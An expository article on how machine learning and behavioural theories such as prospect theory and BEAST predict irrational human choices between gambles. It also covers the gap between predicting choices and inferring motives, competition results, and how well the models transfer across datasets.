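# Machine learning and irrational human behaviour: predicting choices and inferring motives

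## Irrational choices, and the difference between predicting and explaining them

Machine learning is a family of statistical methods that fit a computer program to past examples so that it can make predictions about new ones. Companies and researchers now use these methods on a very large scale to predict human choices. They train a program on records of what people did in many situations, and it estimates the probability of what someone will do in the next. Many of the recorded choices depart from what economists count as rational. The program can often predict such choices anyway, because the departures tend to recur in the same direction, and it can fit a recurring mistake as easily as a recurring good decision. The departures cause more difficulty when someone wants to know why a person chose as they did, or whether the choice did them any good.

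The "why" of a choice is its motive, meaning the wants and beliefs that produce it. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, give the example of Franz, who leaves his office for Starbucks because he wants a coffee and believes that he can get one there and not in the office. Without the want or the belief, the trip would not make sense. A program could predict the trip well from the time of day and Franz's past outings. If no separate part of the program represents what Franz wants or believes, it is a purely predictive model.

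### Mistakes that have a direction

A choice can only be called irrational relative to some standard. For choices between risky options, the usual standard is expected utility theory, which assigns each outcome a number, its utility, that measures how much the person wants it. The value of a gamble is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability, and a rational person takes the gamble with the highest value. Caution can be rational under this theory. Someone for whom 4,000 is only slightly better than 3,000 can rationally refuse a risk that a bolder person would take.

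In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published the answers of 95 people to a pair of hypothetical questions. The first offered a choice between a certain 3,000 Israeli pounds, roughly a month's income for a typical Israeli family, and an 80% chance of 4,000. Four out of five people took the certain 3,000. The second offered a choice between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000, which is the same pair with both chances divided by four. In this case, 65% chose the 20% chance of 4,000. At least 45% of the group must therefore have given the more popular answer to both questions.

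No utility function fits that combination. Set the utility of winning nothing at zero and write u for the utility of a prize. The two popular answers then require:

u(3,000) > 0.80 × u(4,000)

0.25 × u(3,000) < 0.20 × u(4,000), and so, multiplying both sides by four, u(3,000) < 0.80 × u(4,000)

The lines contradict each other whatever values u takes. Kahneman and Tversky called this pattern the certainty effect because people give extra weight to an outcome when it is certain. Lowering the chance of winning from 100% to 80% reduces a gamble's appeal far more than lowering it from 25% to 20%, although both changes cut the chance by a fifth.

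It is an instance of systematic irrationality, a departure from a stated standard of rational choice that recurs in a predictable direction. Random errors, such as misreading a question or ticking the wrong box, can go either way. Over many respondents, they push the answers towards an even split but don't move the majority from one side to the other. The standard must be stated because people dispute it. The French economist Maurice Allais, who devised a problem of this kind in 1953, thought the common answers were reasonable.

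As a description of what people do, though, expected utility theory has few defenders left. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) could already report general agreement that it does not describe individual choice adequately. Their own replacement, prospect theory, changes two things. A value function v takes the place of utility. It measures gains and losses from a reference point, usually the person's present position, flattens out as either grows, and is steeper for losses than for gains. A weighting function π then takes the place of the raw probabilities. Under these rules the two popular answers require only that

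π(0.80) < v(3,000) / v(4,000) < π(0.20) / π(0.25)

where certainty has a weight of 1. In a commonly used version of the two curves, the three quantities come to about 0.61, 0.78 and 0.90, so both answers follow from one set of preferences. With untransformed probabilities the outer two would both be 0.80, and nothing can lie strictly between 0.80 and itself.

Prospect theory fits the answers, but it is still unclear what the weights represent, because a mistake and a real preference would produce the same choices. The question states the odds, so a respondent who gives an 80% chance a weight of 0.61 has not necessarily misjudged them. The low weight may be a slip that the respondent would correct on seeing the algebra, or it may express something the respondent cares about, such as avoiding the regret of giving up a sure 3,000.

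One source of systematic irrationality is that thinking takes effort. Thaler (2016) points out that the standard economic model implies unlimited cognitive ability and willpower. In the 1950s, Herbert Simon, an economist and political scientist, argued that economists should start from people as they are, choosing with limited time, attention, memory and computation, an approach known as bounded rationality. His example of how people cope was satisficing, which means searching until they find something good enough and then stopping. Search engine users do much the same. They click on results near the top of the page even when better ones are lower down, because they stop reading early.

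Such a shortcut can be sensible for a busy person and still produce errors in a consistent direction. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, describe a research programme based on this idea, called resource rationality, which assumes that people maximise expected utility after subtracting the effort of thinking. The approach is attractive because of its breadth. Expected utility theory applies to any new situation but often mispredicts what people do, while the list of known biases describes behaviour in particular situations accurately but gives little guidance on which bias will dominate in the next one.

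### Wants, errors and actions

Economists have mostly inferred what people want from what they choose. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed building the theory of consumer demand on observed purchases alone. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when they could have afforded another, they have shown a preference for the first, and a consistent shopper will not later buy the second while the first is still within budget. Revealed preference, in the broad sense, is the assumption that what people choose shows what they prefer. Economists contrast it with stated preference, which is what people say they want when asked.

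Dietrich and List distinguish a modest version of the idea, in which choices are evidence about preferences that are real states of mind, from a radical version, in which a preference is nothing more than a pattern of choice. An essay on the Oxford University Press blog (2025) gives an example that poses a difficulty for the radical version. A captor offers a prisoner root beer or Tom Collins mix for pressing a lever. To an observer from Mars, the prisoner looks like a caged rat that likes root beer. The prisoner presumably most wants to get out, but no lever offers that.

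Real choices are also noisy, so anyone who infers wants from them has to say something about error. The most common assumption is Boltzmann rationality, which takes its name from a formula in physics. People choose better options more often, and errors become rarer as the difference in value grows. If V(a) is the value of option a, the probability of choosing it is

P(a) = exp(β × V(a)) / (the sum of exp(β × V(b)) over all available options b)

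The number β sets how closely choices follow value. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and at very high β the person almost always picks the higher-value option. With two options and β = 1, the person picks the better one about 73% of the time if the values differ by 1, and about 95% of the time if they differ by 3. Ho and Griffiths use the same form for gambles, with expected utility as the value.

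This kind of noise cannot produce the certainty effect. Dividing both chances by four also divides the gap in expected utility by four. A Boltzmann-rational person who takes the sure 3,000 80% of the time should therefore still choose the 3,000 about 59% of the time in the second question. In a group whose members have different tastes, the share could fall to about 56%, but Kahneman and Tversky observed 35%.

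Computer scientists use terms that separate what an agent wants from the errors it makes. A reward function describes what an agent wants by giving each action in each situation a numerical value. A planner is the process, rational or not, that turns those values into actions. A policy describes what the agent does in every situation.

Suppose Franz gets a reward of 5 from a coffee, −1 from the walk to get it on a dry day or −7 in the rain, and 0 from staying at his desk. His reward function then gives the trip a value of 4 when it is dry and −2 when it is wet. If his planner always picks the option with the higher value, he goes out on every dry day and stays in on every wet one, and that pair of rules is his policy. With a Boltzmann planner with β = 1, he goes out on 98% of dry days and 12% of wet ones.

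Suppose a colleague sees Franz go out in the rain day after day. If the colleague assumes a planner that always picks the higher value, a coffee must be worth more than 7 to Franz. But perhaps Franz walks to Starbucks at eleven out of habit and soon regrets it. In that case the colleague has mistaken a habit for a strong taste for coffee by fitting the behaviour with a false assumption about Franz, an error statisticians call misspecification. This risk is always present in inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that infers reward functions from behaviour, because people's actions depend on both the reward function and the planner. Even knowing Franz's entire policy would not remove the difficulty, as a later case proves.

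### The inversion problem

Ho and Griffiths distinguish forward models, which predict actions from wants and beliefs, from inverse models, which infer wants and beliefs from actions. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg et al. (2023) argue that builders of machine-learning systems often need an inverse model but settle for predicting behaviour. They define an inversion problem as the task of inferring, from what people did, a mental state that the data do not directly record.

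They compare behavioural data to sonar readings. A submarine commander has no window and must rely on the times that sound pulses take to come back. Turning those times into distances requires knowing how fast sound travels in water, which depends on the water's temperature, pressure and salinity. A program with millions of past echoes might forecast the next echo very well without ever calculating how far away anything is. They argue that interpreting behavioural data requires psychology, just as interpreting echoes requires physics. People overlook this problem because a record of clicks seems to need no such translation.

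A fictional smart pantry illustrates the difference between predicting choices and explaining them. It tracks what its owner eats and reorders accordingly, keeping milk in stock and finding new foods the owner likes. The owner also has a weakness for Doritos and had decided to keep only a few small bags in the house. Because the Doritos run out quickly, the pantry orders large bags, and then more of them. It predicts very accurately what the owner will eat, but the owner ends up eating far more Doritos than they want to and is no longer sure the pantry is worth having. Behavioural economists would suspect present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to immediate costs and benefits.

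The same gap exists when a program imitates an expert. To automate the reading of X-rays, developers usually collect images with radiologists' diagnoses, since an independent record of what was physically wrong is rarely available. They train a program to predict these diagnoses, then test it against radiologists' diagnoses of new images. A hospital wants the radiologist's considered judgement, but the recorded diagnosis can differ from it. Kleinberg et al. cite research suggesting that errors may be as much as 25% more common at the end of a shift than at the start. A radiologist who has just seen a run of healthy patients may also feel that a sick one is due. A program that reproduces such errors scores better on the test, because the diagnoses it is tested against contain them too. Developers typically don't record how long the radiologist had been working, which they would need to know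 to correct for tiredness.

Baseball is a rare case where the right answer is written down. The rule book defines the strike zone as a rectangle. Umpires actually call an irregular oval that is shorter and wider, and a robot umpire trained on their calls would learn the oval.

The sonar comparison makes inversion look more promising than it is in one respect. A navy can check its sonar against a rock at a known distance, but nobody can check an estimate of a preference that way. Kleinberg et al. partly concede this. By "preferences" they mean what people would choose if they chose more deliberately, and they add in a note that no one can hope to measure true preferences, "whatever that may even mean". Their target is therefore a hypothetical choice, and two careful people could disagree about what it would be. They also observe that psychologists mostly know the directions of biases and seldom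 their sizes, which are necessary for correcting them.

Partial success is still possible. Once eye-tracking studies had measured how strongly people favour the top of a results page, engineers could discount clicks on highly placed links and improve the ranking without knowing much else about what a searcher had in mind. Kleinberg et al. also suggest that inversion problems may be much more common than tasks in which only behaviour matters. That claim is harder to accept as it stands, because the pantry's record of milk consumption is a good guide to how much milk its owner wants. However, the eating records alone do not show which items are like milk and which are like Doritos.

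### The case for prediction alone

Many economists have long regarded the search for motives as a distraction. The best-known text in this tradition is Milton Friedman's 1953 essay *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, reprinted as Friedman (1966), which argues that the only relevant test of a hypothesis is to compare its predictions with experience. Friedman gives the example of an expert billiard player. An observer could predict the player's shots very well by assuming that the player knows the geometry and does the calculations instantly. In Friedman's view, it doesn't matter that this assumption is false, because accurate predictions are enough to justify it. Blackford quotes the passage in *Economists Should Stop Defending Milton Friedman's Pseudo-science* in order to attack it.

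This is a serious argument, and finding expected utility theory psychologically absurd does not answer it. Friedman also wanted predictions about the consequences of "any change in circumstances", not just accuracy on familiar data, and he stressed that if one hypothesis fits the available evidence, infinitely many do. For example, if a government taxes a product and its price rises by exactly the amount of the tax, the seller could be a competitive market with a flat supply curve or a monopolist facing demand of a suitable shape. The price record cannot show which explanation is right, but the two would predict different results if the largest seller were broken up. Friedman thought the choice between hypotheses that fit equally well was partly arbitrary, with simplicity and fruitfulness as guides. Economists and statisticians use the term identification for the underlying question of whether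 the available data could in principle single out one explanation among its rivals.

The economic theorists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer took the argument much further in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, an essay that first circulated in 2005. They were answering colleagues who wanted to test economic theories against brain scans and psychological measurements. As Dietrich and List reconstruct the position, only choices should count as evidence for or against an economic theory, and the theory's content is only what it implies about choices. Two theories that imply the same choices are therefore the same theory. On this view, a theory drawn from psychology adds something only if it predicts new behaviour, and economists can then test that prediction on choices without considering where the theory came from.

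The economist Noah Smith replied with an example from finance in *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (Noahpinion, 2015). Stock market returns are slightly predictable over long periods. One explanation is that investors' appetite for risk rises and falls, and another is that their expectations are mistaken. In the standard equation, the price depends on a term for preferences multiplied by a term for expectations, so it is impossible to tell from prices alone which of the two changed, but a survey of investors' expectations might help. If the survey answers also help to forecast prices, they pass the same predictive test that was used to argue they were unnecessary.

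Gul and Pesendorfer could accept that example, because the survey has led to a new prediction about behaviour. Their dilemma then excludes less than it seems to. On their terms, two accounts of a motive are equivalent only if they agree about every choice a person could face, which is a much stronger condition than agreeing about the choices in one company's database. Dietrich and List reject the position even in its strict form, because a scientific theory can be about more than the evidence for it. Archaeologists, for example, have only pots and ruins as evidence, but their theories are about how people lived. Dietrich and List do agree with Gul and Pesendorfer that economics should not be reduced to brain science, since wants and beliefs belong to a different level of description from neurons. Smith's Noahpinion post also favoured the pair on the practical question. Ten years after their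 essay, Smith judged that psychology had made modest, real contributions to economics, but he could name hardly any from neuroscience.

### What a behavioural model is for

People sometimes say that a program predicts human behaviour "without motives". They may mean that the program doesn't represent the person's motive, or that the program wants nothing itself. A program can represent a person's motives without having any of its own. For example, a spreadsheet that computes prospect theory contains numbers that stand for how much a person values gains and losses, but nobody supposes that the spreadsheet wants anything. The eight cases that follow mainly concern whether a program represents the motive of the person it predicts.

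How much it matters that a forecast leaves out the motive depends on how the forecast will be used. In the pantry example, suppose a wholesaler wants to know how many bags of Doritos the neighbourhood will get through next month, with the same products on sale at the same prices. The wholesaler needs accurate forecasts under familiar conditions and can check them against new records of the same sort. Here Friedman's test and ordinary machine-learning practice coincide, and an account of why people eat Doritos is worth having only if it makes the forecasts more accurate.

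Suppose next that the manufacturer stops selling large bags. The records contain few households that had only small bags available, so the program has little data on which to base a forecast. A person who eats whatever is open will probably stop after one small bag, while a hungry person will open another, yet the two may have left identical records while large bags were on sale. A model's transfer is how well it predicts behaviour in a setting other than the one it was trained in. Ho and Griffiths warn that machine-learning systems can struggle even in a closely related domain, and they argue that this kind of generalisation requires the causal principles behind people's decisions. A company that has time to wait can take an easier route, which is to make the change, collect new records and train the program again. A government choosing between pension rules cannot do this, because the rules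 take decades to show their effects.

The pantry's owner has a different goal, which is a kitchen stocked in a way they would endorse. Even accurate forecasts of eating that transfer well cannot determine what that is, because someone has to decide which of the owner's conflicting inclinations should count. Gul and Pesendorfer recognised this and distrusted such decisions. They called judging people's welfare by anything other than their choices "a form of social activism". Smith answered in the Noahpinion post that judging welfare by choices is also a value judgement.

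Even someone who sides with Gul and Pesendorfer can draw on more evidence than the pantry has recorded. Before the pantry took over the shopping, the owner used to look at the large bags in the shop and buy small ones. That was also a choice, and it is good evidence that the owner wanted help with restraint. The pantry has no record of it because it only began collecting data when it took over.

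## Choices between gambles: theory, machine learning and the two combined

Laboratory gambles are a good test of how well a program can predict irrational choices. The experimenter sets every prize and probability, pays people according to what they choose, and records every choice, so the data have few of the gaps that the pantry's records had. Psychologists have also catalogued many departures from expected utility theory, and one experiment can include a dozen or more of them. Programs now predict these choices well, including the departures. For a long time, though, machine learning predicted them well only when it was combined with a psychological theory. How much theory is still needed depends on how much data there is and on how far the new gambles differ from those the program learned from.

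### The 2018 competition

In 2018 researchers at the Technion and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem held an open competition, CPC18, to predict how people choose between two gambles. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) describes the data, 694,500 choices by 926 people on 270 problems. Each person, usually a student, worked through 30 problems and chose 25 times in each. After the first five choices in a problem, the screen showed what both gambles had just paid. Some problems left out the probabilities of one gamble. The experimenters paid each person a fee for turning up, plus the outcome of one choice picked at random.

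The problems came from a space in which 14 well-known anomalies occur, including the certainty effect. Some of these anomalies involve opposite biases, so a program can't succeed by applying one bias everywhere. For example, people tend to give a rare outcome too much weight when they read its probability, but too little when they have learned about it from repeated plays.

Entrants could train their programs on 210 of the problems. They had to submit finished code before the organisers published the other 60, so they could not tune their programs to those problems. For each of the 60, the program predicted what share of people would choose a given gamble in each of five successive blocks of five choices. The organisers ranked the entries by mean squared error, the average squared gap between the predicted and actual shares.

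They also converted this error into a more intuitive score, the equivalent number of observations. An experimenter who wants to know how the next person will choose in a new problem could skip the program, watch some other people face the problem, and use their average. The score is the number of people whose average would predict as well as the program does. Write s² for the variance between people's choice rates, and d² for the squared distance between the program's prediction and the true rate in the population. An average over n people has an expected squared error of s²/n, so the two methods tie when

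n = s² / d²

Doubling the score therefore means halving the squared error. On one subset of the competition's problems, predictions that scored about 15 were typically off by ten percentage points.

The competition received twenty models by the deadline. The winner, which combined machine learning with a behavioural theory, scored 23.7. The runner-up used no machine learning and scored 22.7, a gap that could be due to chance. The only entry without behavioural theory came 16th with 15.2, so its squared error was more than 50% larger than the winner's.

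One entry is weak evidence against theory-free machine learning, since a stronger team might have done better under the same restriction. But the result fits the findings of *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues, 2019), which used data from an earlier competition, held in 2015. A wide range of standard algorithms predicted very poorly when given only the numbers describing each gamble. The likely cause was too little data. The 2015 competition offered 90 training problems, each described by about a dozen numbers, and people's choices are noisy. A flexible program trained on such data fits the noise as well as the real patterns, which is called overfitting.

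### How BEAST works

Both of the top entries built on BEAST, short for "best estimate and sampling tools", a model that Ido Erev and colleagues had published in 2017. Where prospect theory reweights the probabilities, BEAST assumes that a person works out roughly what each gamble is worth and also imagines a few ways it might turn out. As Bourgin and colleagues write the rule, the person prefers gamble A to gamble B if

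(BEV_A − BEV_B) + (ST_A − ST_B) + e > 0

BEV is the person's best estimate of a gamble's expected value (its average payoff). ST is the average of a few imagined outcomes, and e is random noise. The imagined outcomes come from four "sampling tools". One draws outcomes according to their actual odds, and another draws them as if all were equally likely. A sign tool records only whether a payoff is a gain or a loss, and a pessimistic tool uses the worst outcome.

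The program simulates thousands of people who differ in how many outcomes they imagine and how they imagine them, and it predicts the share who prefer each gamble. *How Many Mechanisms?* (2026) lists the published settings, under which a simulated person imagines at most three outcomes.

These pieces can produce the certainty effect without any weighting curve. In a scaled-down version of Kahneman and Tversky's questions, the choice is between a sure 3 and an 80% chance of 4. The gamble has a slightly higher expected value, 3.2. But it is worth only 2 if its two outcomes are treated as equally likely, its worst outcome is 0, and it yields a gain only four times in five. Three of the four tools therefore favour the sure 3.

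The second question divides both chances by four. Treating outcomes as equally likely now favours the larger prize instead of the smaller one, because it makes the 20% chance of 4 worth 2 and the 25% chance of 3 worth 1.5. Pessimism no longer favours the smaller prize, because the worst outcome of both gambles is nothing. The difference in the chance of a gain has also shrunk, from 20 percentage points to 5. A simulated crowd therefore leans towards the sure 3 in the first question and towards the larger prize in the second, as the real crowd did.

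BEAST did much better than older models on the kind of problem those models were designed for. Plonsky and colleagues compared them on the 48 test problems that stated all the probabilities, using only choices made before any feedback. BEAST scored 15.2, and the best version of prospect theory scored 7.2. The comparison should have favoured prospect theory, because the researchers fitted it to problems of exactly this type, while BEAST's settings also had to suit problems with feedback and missing probabilities.

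The ranking is less settled than those numbers suggest because, as Agassi and Plonsky point out, large comparisons of models have produced conflicting results. A variant of prospect theory came first in a 2022 study by He, Analytis and Bhatia, and variants of BEAST did in two competitions. Erev was also among the organisers of CPC18, who published BEAST as a baseline that anyone could build on. That alone might explain why all seven entries that combined theory with machine learning used BEAST or a close variant.

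### Adding machine learning to the theory

The winning program is now called BEAST-GB. GB stands for gradient boosting, a machine-learning method built from decision trees. A tree sorts problems into groups with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether one gamble has the higher expected value, and makes a single prediction for each group. Gradient boosting adds trees one after another, fitting each new tree to the errors that the earlier ones left.

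BEAST-GB gives the trees 38 pieces of information about each problem. Many describe the gambles, another 13 are based on the individual mechanisms that BEAST assumes, and one is BEAST's own prediction. A tree can therefore learn, for example, that BEAST is usually right but overstates the appeal of a gamble when losses are likely. The errors grew when Plonsky and colleagues removed either those 13 features or BEAST's prediction, so both contributed to the model's accuracy.

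Machine learning mostly made small corrections to BEAST's predictions. The winner's predictions correlated at 0.963 with BEAST's, and the runner-up, a version of BEAST adjusted by hand, predicted choices almost as well. Plonsky and colleagues see the high correlation as an advantage, because the main parts of BEAST can then explain nearly any prediction of the combined model. The explanation is weakest where the trees departed from BEAST's predictions, which is where machine learning contributed something.

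Bourgin and colleagues combined theory and machine learning in another way. They generated roughly 100,000 new problems, recorded what BEAST predicted for each, and trained a neural network on those predictions as though they were human choices. A neural network is a program made of many layers of simple adjustable calculations that can approximate almost any relationship given enough data. The researchers then adjusted the network slightly on the small set of real choices. It reached record accuracy on the data from both competitions, with only the numbers that describe the gambles as input.

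Both methods used theory to make up for a lack of data, so they don't show whether machine learning would still need theory if data were plentiful.

### Ten thousand gambles

Four of the five members of the winning team then worked on a much larger experiment. *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues, 2021) analysed online participants' choices on 9,831 problems. The largest earlier dataset had fewer than 300.

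Peterson and colleagues used the data to compare whole families of theories. Economists who apply expected utility theory normally pick a formula for the utility curve, so poor predictions could be due to either the theory or the formula. The team instead let a neural network find the best curve of any shape. The rest of this "neural expected utility" model kept the theory's structure, and a Boltzmann rule turned the values of the two gambles into a probability of choosing each.

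Each model relaxed one more assumption than the one before. Neural prospect theory also learned a weighting curve for the probabilities. The next model could combine a gamble's prizes and probabilities in any way, as long as it valued each gamble separately. The last, called context-dependent, did not value the gambles separately. It used the full description of both to predict the probability of choosing one of them.

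The table shows how often four of the models correctly predicted which gamble most people would choose, in problems they had not trained on.

| Model | What it can learn | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Neural expected utility | One utility curve | 81.41% |
| Neural prospect theory | One utility curve and one weighting curve | 82.33% |
| Mixture of theories | Two curves of each kind, blended according to the problem | 84.15% |
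| Context-dependent network | Any relationship between the two gambles and the choice | 84.81% |

The best model predicted the majority choice correctly in 34 more problems per thousand than the worst. This measure misses some of the improvement, because a model that predicts 51% of people will choose a gamble gets full credit even if 95% do. Peterson and colleagues used squared error as their main measure, and on that measure the largest single gain came from letting each gamble's value depend on the other gamble.

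Much of what the networks learned matched textbook accounts. The utility curve flattened as gains grew and differed between gains and losses. The weighting curve gave extra weight to low and medium probabilities, but much less than earlier studies had found. Peterson and colleagues attribute the smaller effect partly to their wider range of problems, since older experiments concentrated on gambles likely to reveal a bias.

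The main new result was the importance of context. In both expected utility theory and prospect theory, a gamble has the same value whatever the alternative is. To find out which features mattered, Peterson and colleagues let the curves depend on different parts of the problem. Predictions barely improved when the utility of a prize could depend on the other prizes in the same gamble, but improved a great deal when it could depend on the prizes in both gambles. Letting it depend on the probabilities as well added little. A commentary on the study, *To predict human choice, consider the context* (2021), attributes the poor predictions of popular theories mainly to their assumption that people judge each option in isolation. BEAST already compared outcomes across gambles, but it fell behind the context-dependent network as the training data grew.

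A network of this kind offers little insight into why people choose as they do. Peterson and colleagues therefore looked for problems where it did much better than the classic theories, and they found two main groups. In the first, every outcome of one gamble was better than every outcome of the other. In the second, the choice was between a likely loss and a very uncertain gamble.

They built the mixture of theories around these cases. It has two utility curves, one that treats gains and losses symmetrically and one that is steeper for losses. It also has two probability weighting curves, one that leaves probabilities unchanged and one that inflates small ones. Two small networks take both gambles as input and set how much each curve contributes. When one gamble is plainly worse, the model ignores the curves and predicts that a fixed share of people will choose the worse gamble anyway.

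The mixture is 84.15% accurate, less than a percentage point below the unconstrained network, and it needs less data. It is also much easier to interpret because each of its curves comes from a familiar theory, although the part that selects between the curves is still hard to interpret. The largest and smallest prizes and the spread of outcomes best predicted which utility curve it used. Those are only correlations with a network's output, however, and the model has no explicit rule for when people become averse to losses.

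### How much a theory leaves unexplained

An accuracy of 82% could mean that prospect theory misses a lot, or that people are too erratic for anything to do better. Economists have a measure that distinguishes these possibilities. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, describes it under the name completeness. It compares a theory with two benchmarks, a naive guess and the best prediction anyone could make from the same information:

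completeness = (naive error − theory's error) / (naive error − best possible error)

If the naive error is 100, the theory's error is 70 and the lowest possible error is 60, the theory is 75% complete. It accounts for three quarters of the predictable variation, even though its error is still far from zero.

When many people have faced exactly the same problem, their average choice is the best possible prediction. Otherwise, researchers can use a flexible machine-learning model as a stand-in for that average. Even if the model is a black box, meaning that nobody can easily interpret its workings, its flexibility makes it useful for estimating how much there is to explain.

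We can apply the formula to the accuracies in the table, taking a coin toss as the naive guess and the context-dependent network as the best possible predictor. Neural expected utility is then about 90% complete, neural prospect theory 93% and the mixture 98%. These percentages make the theories look better than they are, because a coin toss is a very weak baseline. Even so, expected utility theory accounts for most of what is predictable about the majority's choice. People demonstrably violate the theory in regular ways, but in a broad sample of gambles those violations change the majority's choice in only a small share of cases.

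Liang reports that prospect theory is nearly complete when people value simple gambles, but far from complete when they value gambles with unknown probabilities.

Machine learning can also search for cases that a theory gets wrong. Liang describes a procedure by Sendhil Mullainathan and Ashesh Rambachan in which one program proposes patterns of choice and another tries to fit them with expected utility theory. If the second program can't fit a pattern, that pattern is an anomaly. The procedure rediscovered the problem Allais devised in 1953 and found others that no one had documented. Experimental subjects violated the theory in the new cases too. Researchers still had to work out what the new anomalies had in common.

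### New people

All the accuracies so far come from testing a model on new problems from the same experiment. That guards against overfitting, but a model can still score well by learning something peculiar to the experiment.

Thomas, Straub and colleagues at the Technical University of Darmstadt checked for this in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* (2024). The study began as a course project, according to TU Darmstadt's *Dataset bias in machine learned theories of economic decisions* (2024). They trained some models on the laboratory choices from the 2015 competition and others on the online choices that Peterson's group had collected, then tested each model on both datasets. The table converts their results into typical misses in percentage points.

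| Model | Training data | Miss on laboratory choices | Miss on online choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEAST | Laboratory | 9.9 | 15.9 |
| Neural network | Laboratory | 7.3 | 16.6 |
| Neural network | Online | 13.9 | 11.4 |
| Context-dependent network | Online | 14.2 | 11.5 |

The networks trained on online data learned from far more problems, yet they predicted laboratory choices less well than BEAST, a theory with a few adjustable parameters. The context-dependent network did poorly partly because it cannot take missing probabilities or feedback as input. Peterson's group had excluded problems with these features from its analysis, and the Darmstadt group included them. But the other network trained on online data did receive this information, and it predicted laboratory choices almost as badly.

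BEAST, a model built on theory, also transferred poorly in the other direction. Its typical error rose from 9.9 points on the laboratory data to 15.9 on the online data. Since very different models failed in a similar way, the two groups of participants most likely behaved differently.

Thomas and colleagues found that the disagreement grew with how much better one gamble was than the other. The clearest cases involve stochastic dominance, where one gamble gives at least as good a chance as the other of winning any given amount or more, and a better chance for at least one amount. Choosing the dominated gamble is a mistake for anyone who prefers more money to less. The share of people choosing the better gamble in such problems was mostly between 84% and 100% in the laboratory, and mostly between 62% and 97% online.

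The researchers suspected that the online participants were paying less attention, so they added two kinds of noise to the predictions of the network trained on laboratory choices. The resulting model assumes that some people guess at random. The rest choose as laboratory participants would, except that a constant factor shrinks the log-odds of their choices, which moves every probability towards one half. The model fit best with 27.6% of people guessing and a factor of 0.62. If 95% of laboratory participants choose the better gamble, for example, the model predicts that about 86% of the online participants who aren't guessing will choose it, and about 76% of all online participants.

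Those two numbers alone reduced the network's typical error on online choices from 16.6 to 12.4 points, close to the 11.4 of a network trained on thousands of online problems. The online networks had therefore probably learned, in part, to predict the effects of inattention. The mixture of theories includes a fixed share of people who choose a plainly worse gamble, and that share may also reflect the number of bored participants as much as any feature of human judgement.

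The diagnosis is plausible but incomplete. The dataset records only the share of people who chose each gamble, so the researchers could not check whether individuals were guessing. Peterson's group had repeated its main results on 1,000 problems with new participants, but they were also recruited online. Laboratory data are not necessarily a better guide. Thomas and colleagues cite studies in which laboratory participants often ignored instructions, and one in which online workers did better on an attention check. The noisier online data may also be more useful for predicting how distracted people choose on their phones.

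### New gambles

The Darmstadt results concern two datasets. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2023) uses 44 datasets from 14 published papers, with a different group of people in each dataset. In all of them, participants stated the certainty equivalent of a gamble, the sure payment they considered just as good. The paper compares expected utility theory and prospect theory with two black-box methods, including a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

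When each method was trained and tested on the same group of people, both black boxes beat both theories in 38 of the 44 groups. On average, prospect theory's error was 6% larger than the random forest's, and expected utility theory's was 21% larger.

They then trained each method on one group and tested it on another, for every possible pair. Some groups are harder to predict than others, so they divided each error by the smallest error that any of the methods achieved when fitted directly to the target group. In the easiest 5% of pairs, prospect theory and the random forest both came within 2% of that minimum. In the hardest 5%, prospect theory's error was at least 2.62 times the minimum, and the random forest's was at least 6.42 times. The forest was sometimes much worse than prospect theory and rarely much better. Training on three groups at once reduced the difference between the two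 methods but did not eliminate it.

The black boxes predicted the choices of new people as well as the theories did, but fell behind when the gambles were new. To test whether they had fallen behind because they had learned local quirks, Andrews and colleagues used a study that had offered almost exactly the same 27 gambles in 30 countries. When they moved models between those countries, the theories lost their advantage, and the range of errors was practically the same for every method.

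A small example adapted from theirs shows why. Suppose the only training data is one person's valuation of a coin toss that pays 10 dollars or nothing, which they value at 3 dollars. Expected utility theory can fit this with a utility curve that raises each prize to the power of about 0.58. A decision tree can fit it equally well by predicting 3 dollars for every gamble. For a gamble that pays 20 dollars with a 10% chance and 10 dollars otherwise, the utility curve gives a value of about 10.9 dollars. The tree still predicts 3 dollars, although the gamble can't pay less than 10.

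The theory's advantage comes from assuming a relationship between gambles, which helps only if the assumption is roughly true. There is some evidence that the advantage holds outside the laboratory. Liang cites a study of conditional cash transfers, which are welfare payments with conditions such as sending children to school. In that study, models with an economic structure gave better policy recommendations for new settings than black-box models did.

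BEAST-GB complicates the contrast because it is largely a machine-learning model but still transfers well. Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning*, tested it on two large datasets, where it predicted more accurately than neural networks trained on extensive data and than dozens of behavioural models. It also predicted well in experimental settings it had not seen, better than simply carrying over the choices people had made in other settings. It kept its advantage even where BEAST alone did badly.

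This is consistent with the findings of Andrews and colleagues, despite the apparent conflict. Their random forest was given only each gamble's prizes and probabilities. For an unfamiliar gamble, BEAST-GB starts from BEAST's prediction, which is based on a theory of how gambles relate to one another. Its trees only have to learn where the theory needs correcting. The two studies used different tasks and models, so they do not show how well BEAST-GB would perform on the 44 groups. But they suggest that the black boxes' weakness was a lack of structure, which a theory can supply even to a very flexible model.

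### What a utility curve stands for

The context-dependent network only predicts choices and has no component representing what a person wants. Neural expected utility has a utility curve, which looks like such a component, but researchers obtain the curve by searching for numbers that make the formula reproduce people's choices. We should be cautious about reading it as a motive, because it may describe how much people want each amount of money or may only summarise what they chose. Gul and Pesendorfer would be satisfied with a summary of choices.

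A good fit does little to rule out the second reading. Liang describes a measure called restrictiveness, which Fudenberg and colleagues calculated by fitting a theory to randomly generated patterns of behaviour. A score of 0 means the theory can fit anything, and a score of 1 means it fits random patterns no better than a crude baseline. For gambles with two outcomes, a popular version of prospect theory scored only 0.28. It would have fitted many patterns that people never show, so its success in fitting the real one is weak evidence that it has found the right structure. Its success with new gambles is better evidence, because its curves were already fixed. But this success only shows that a regularity in choice carries over to new gambles, and that regularity could have several causes.

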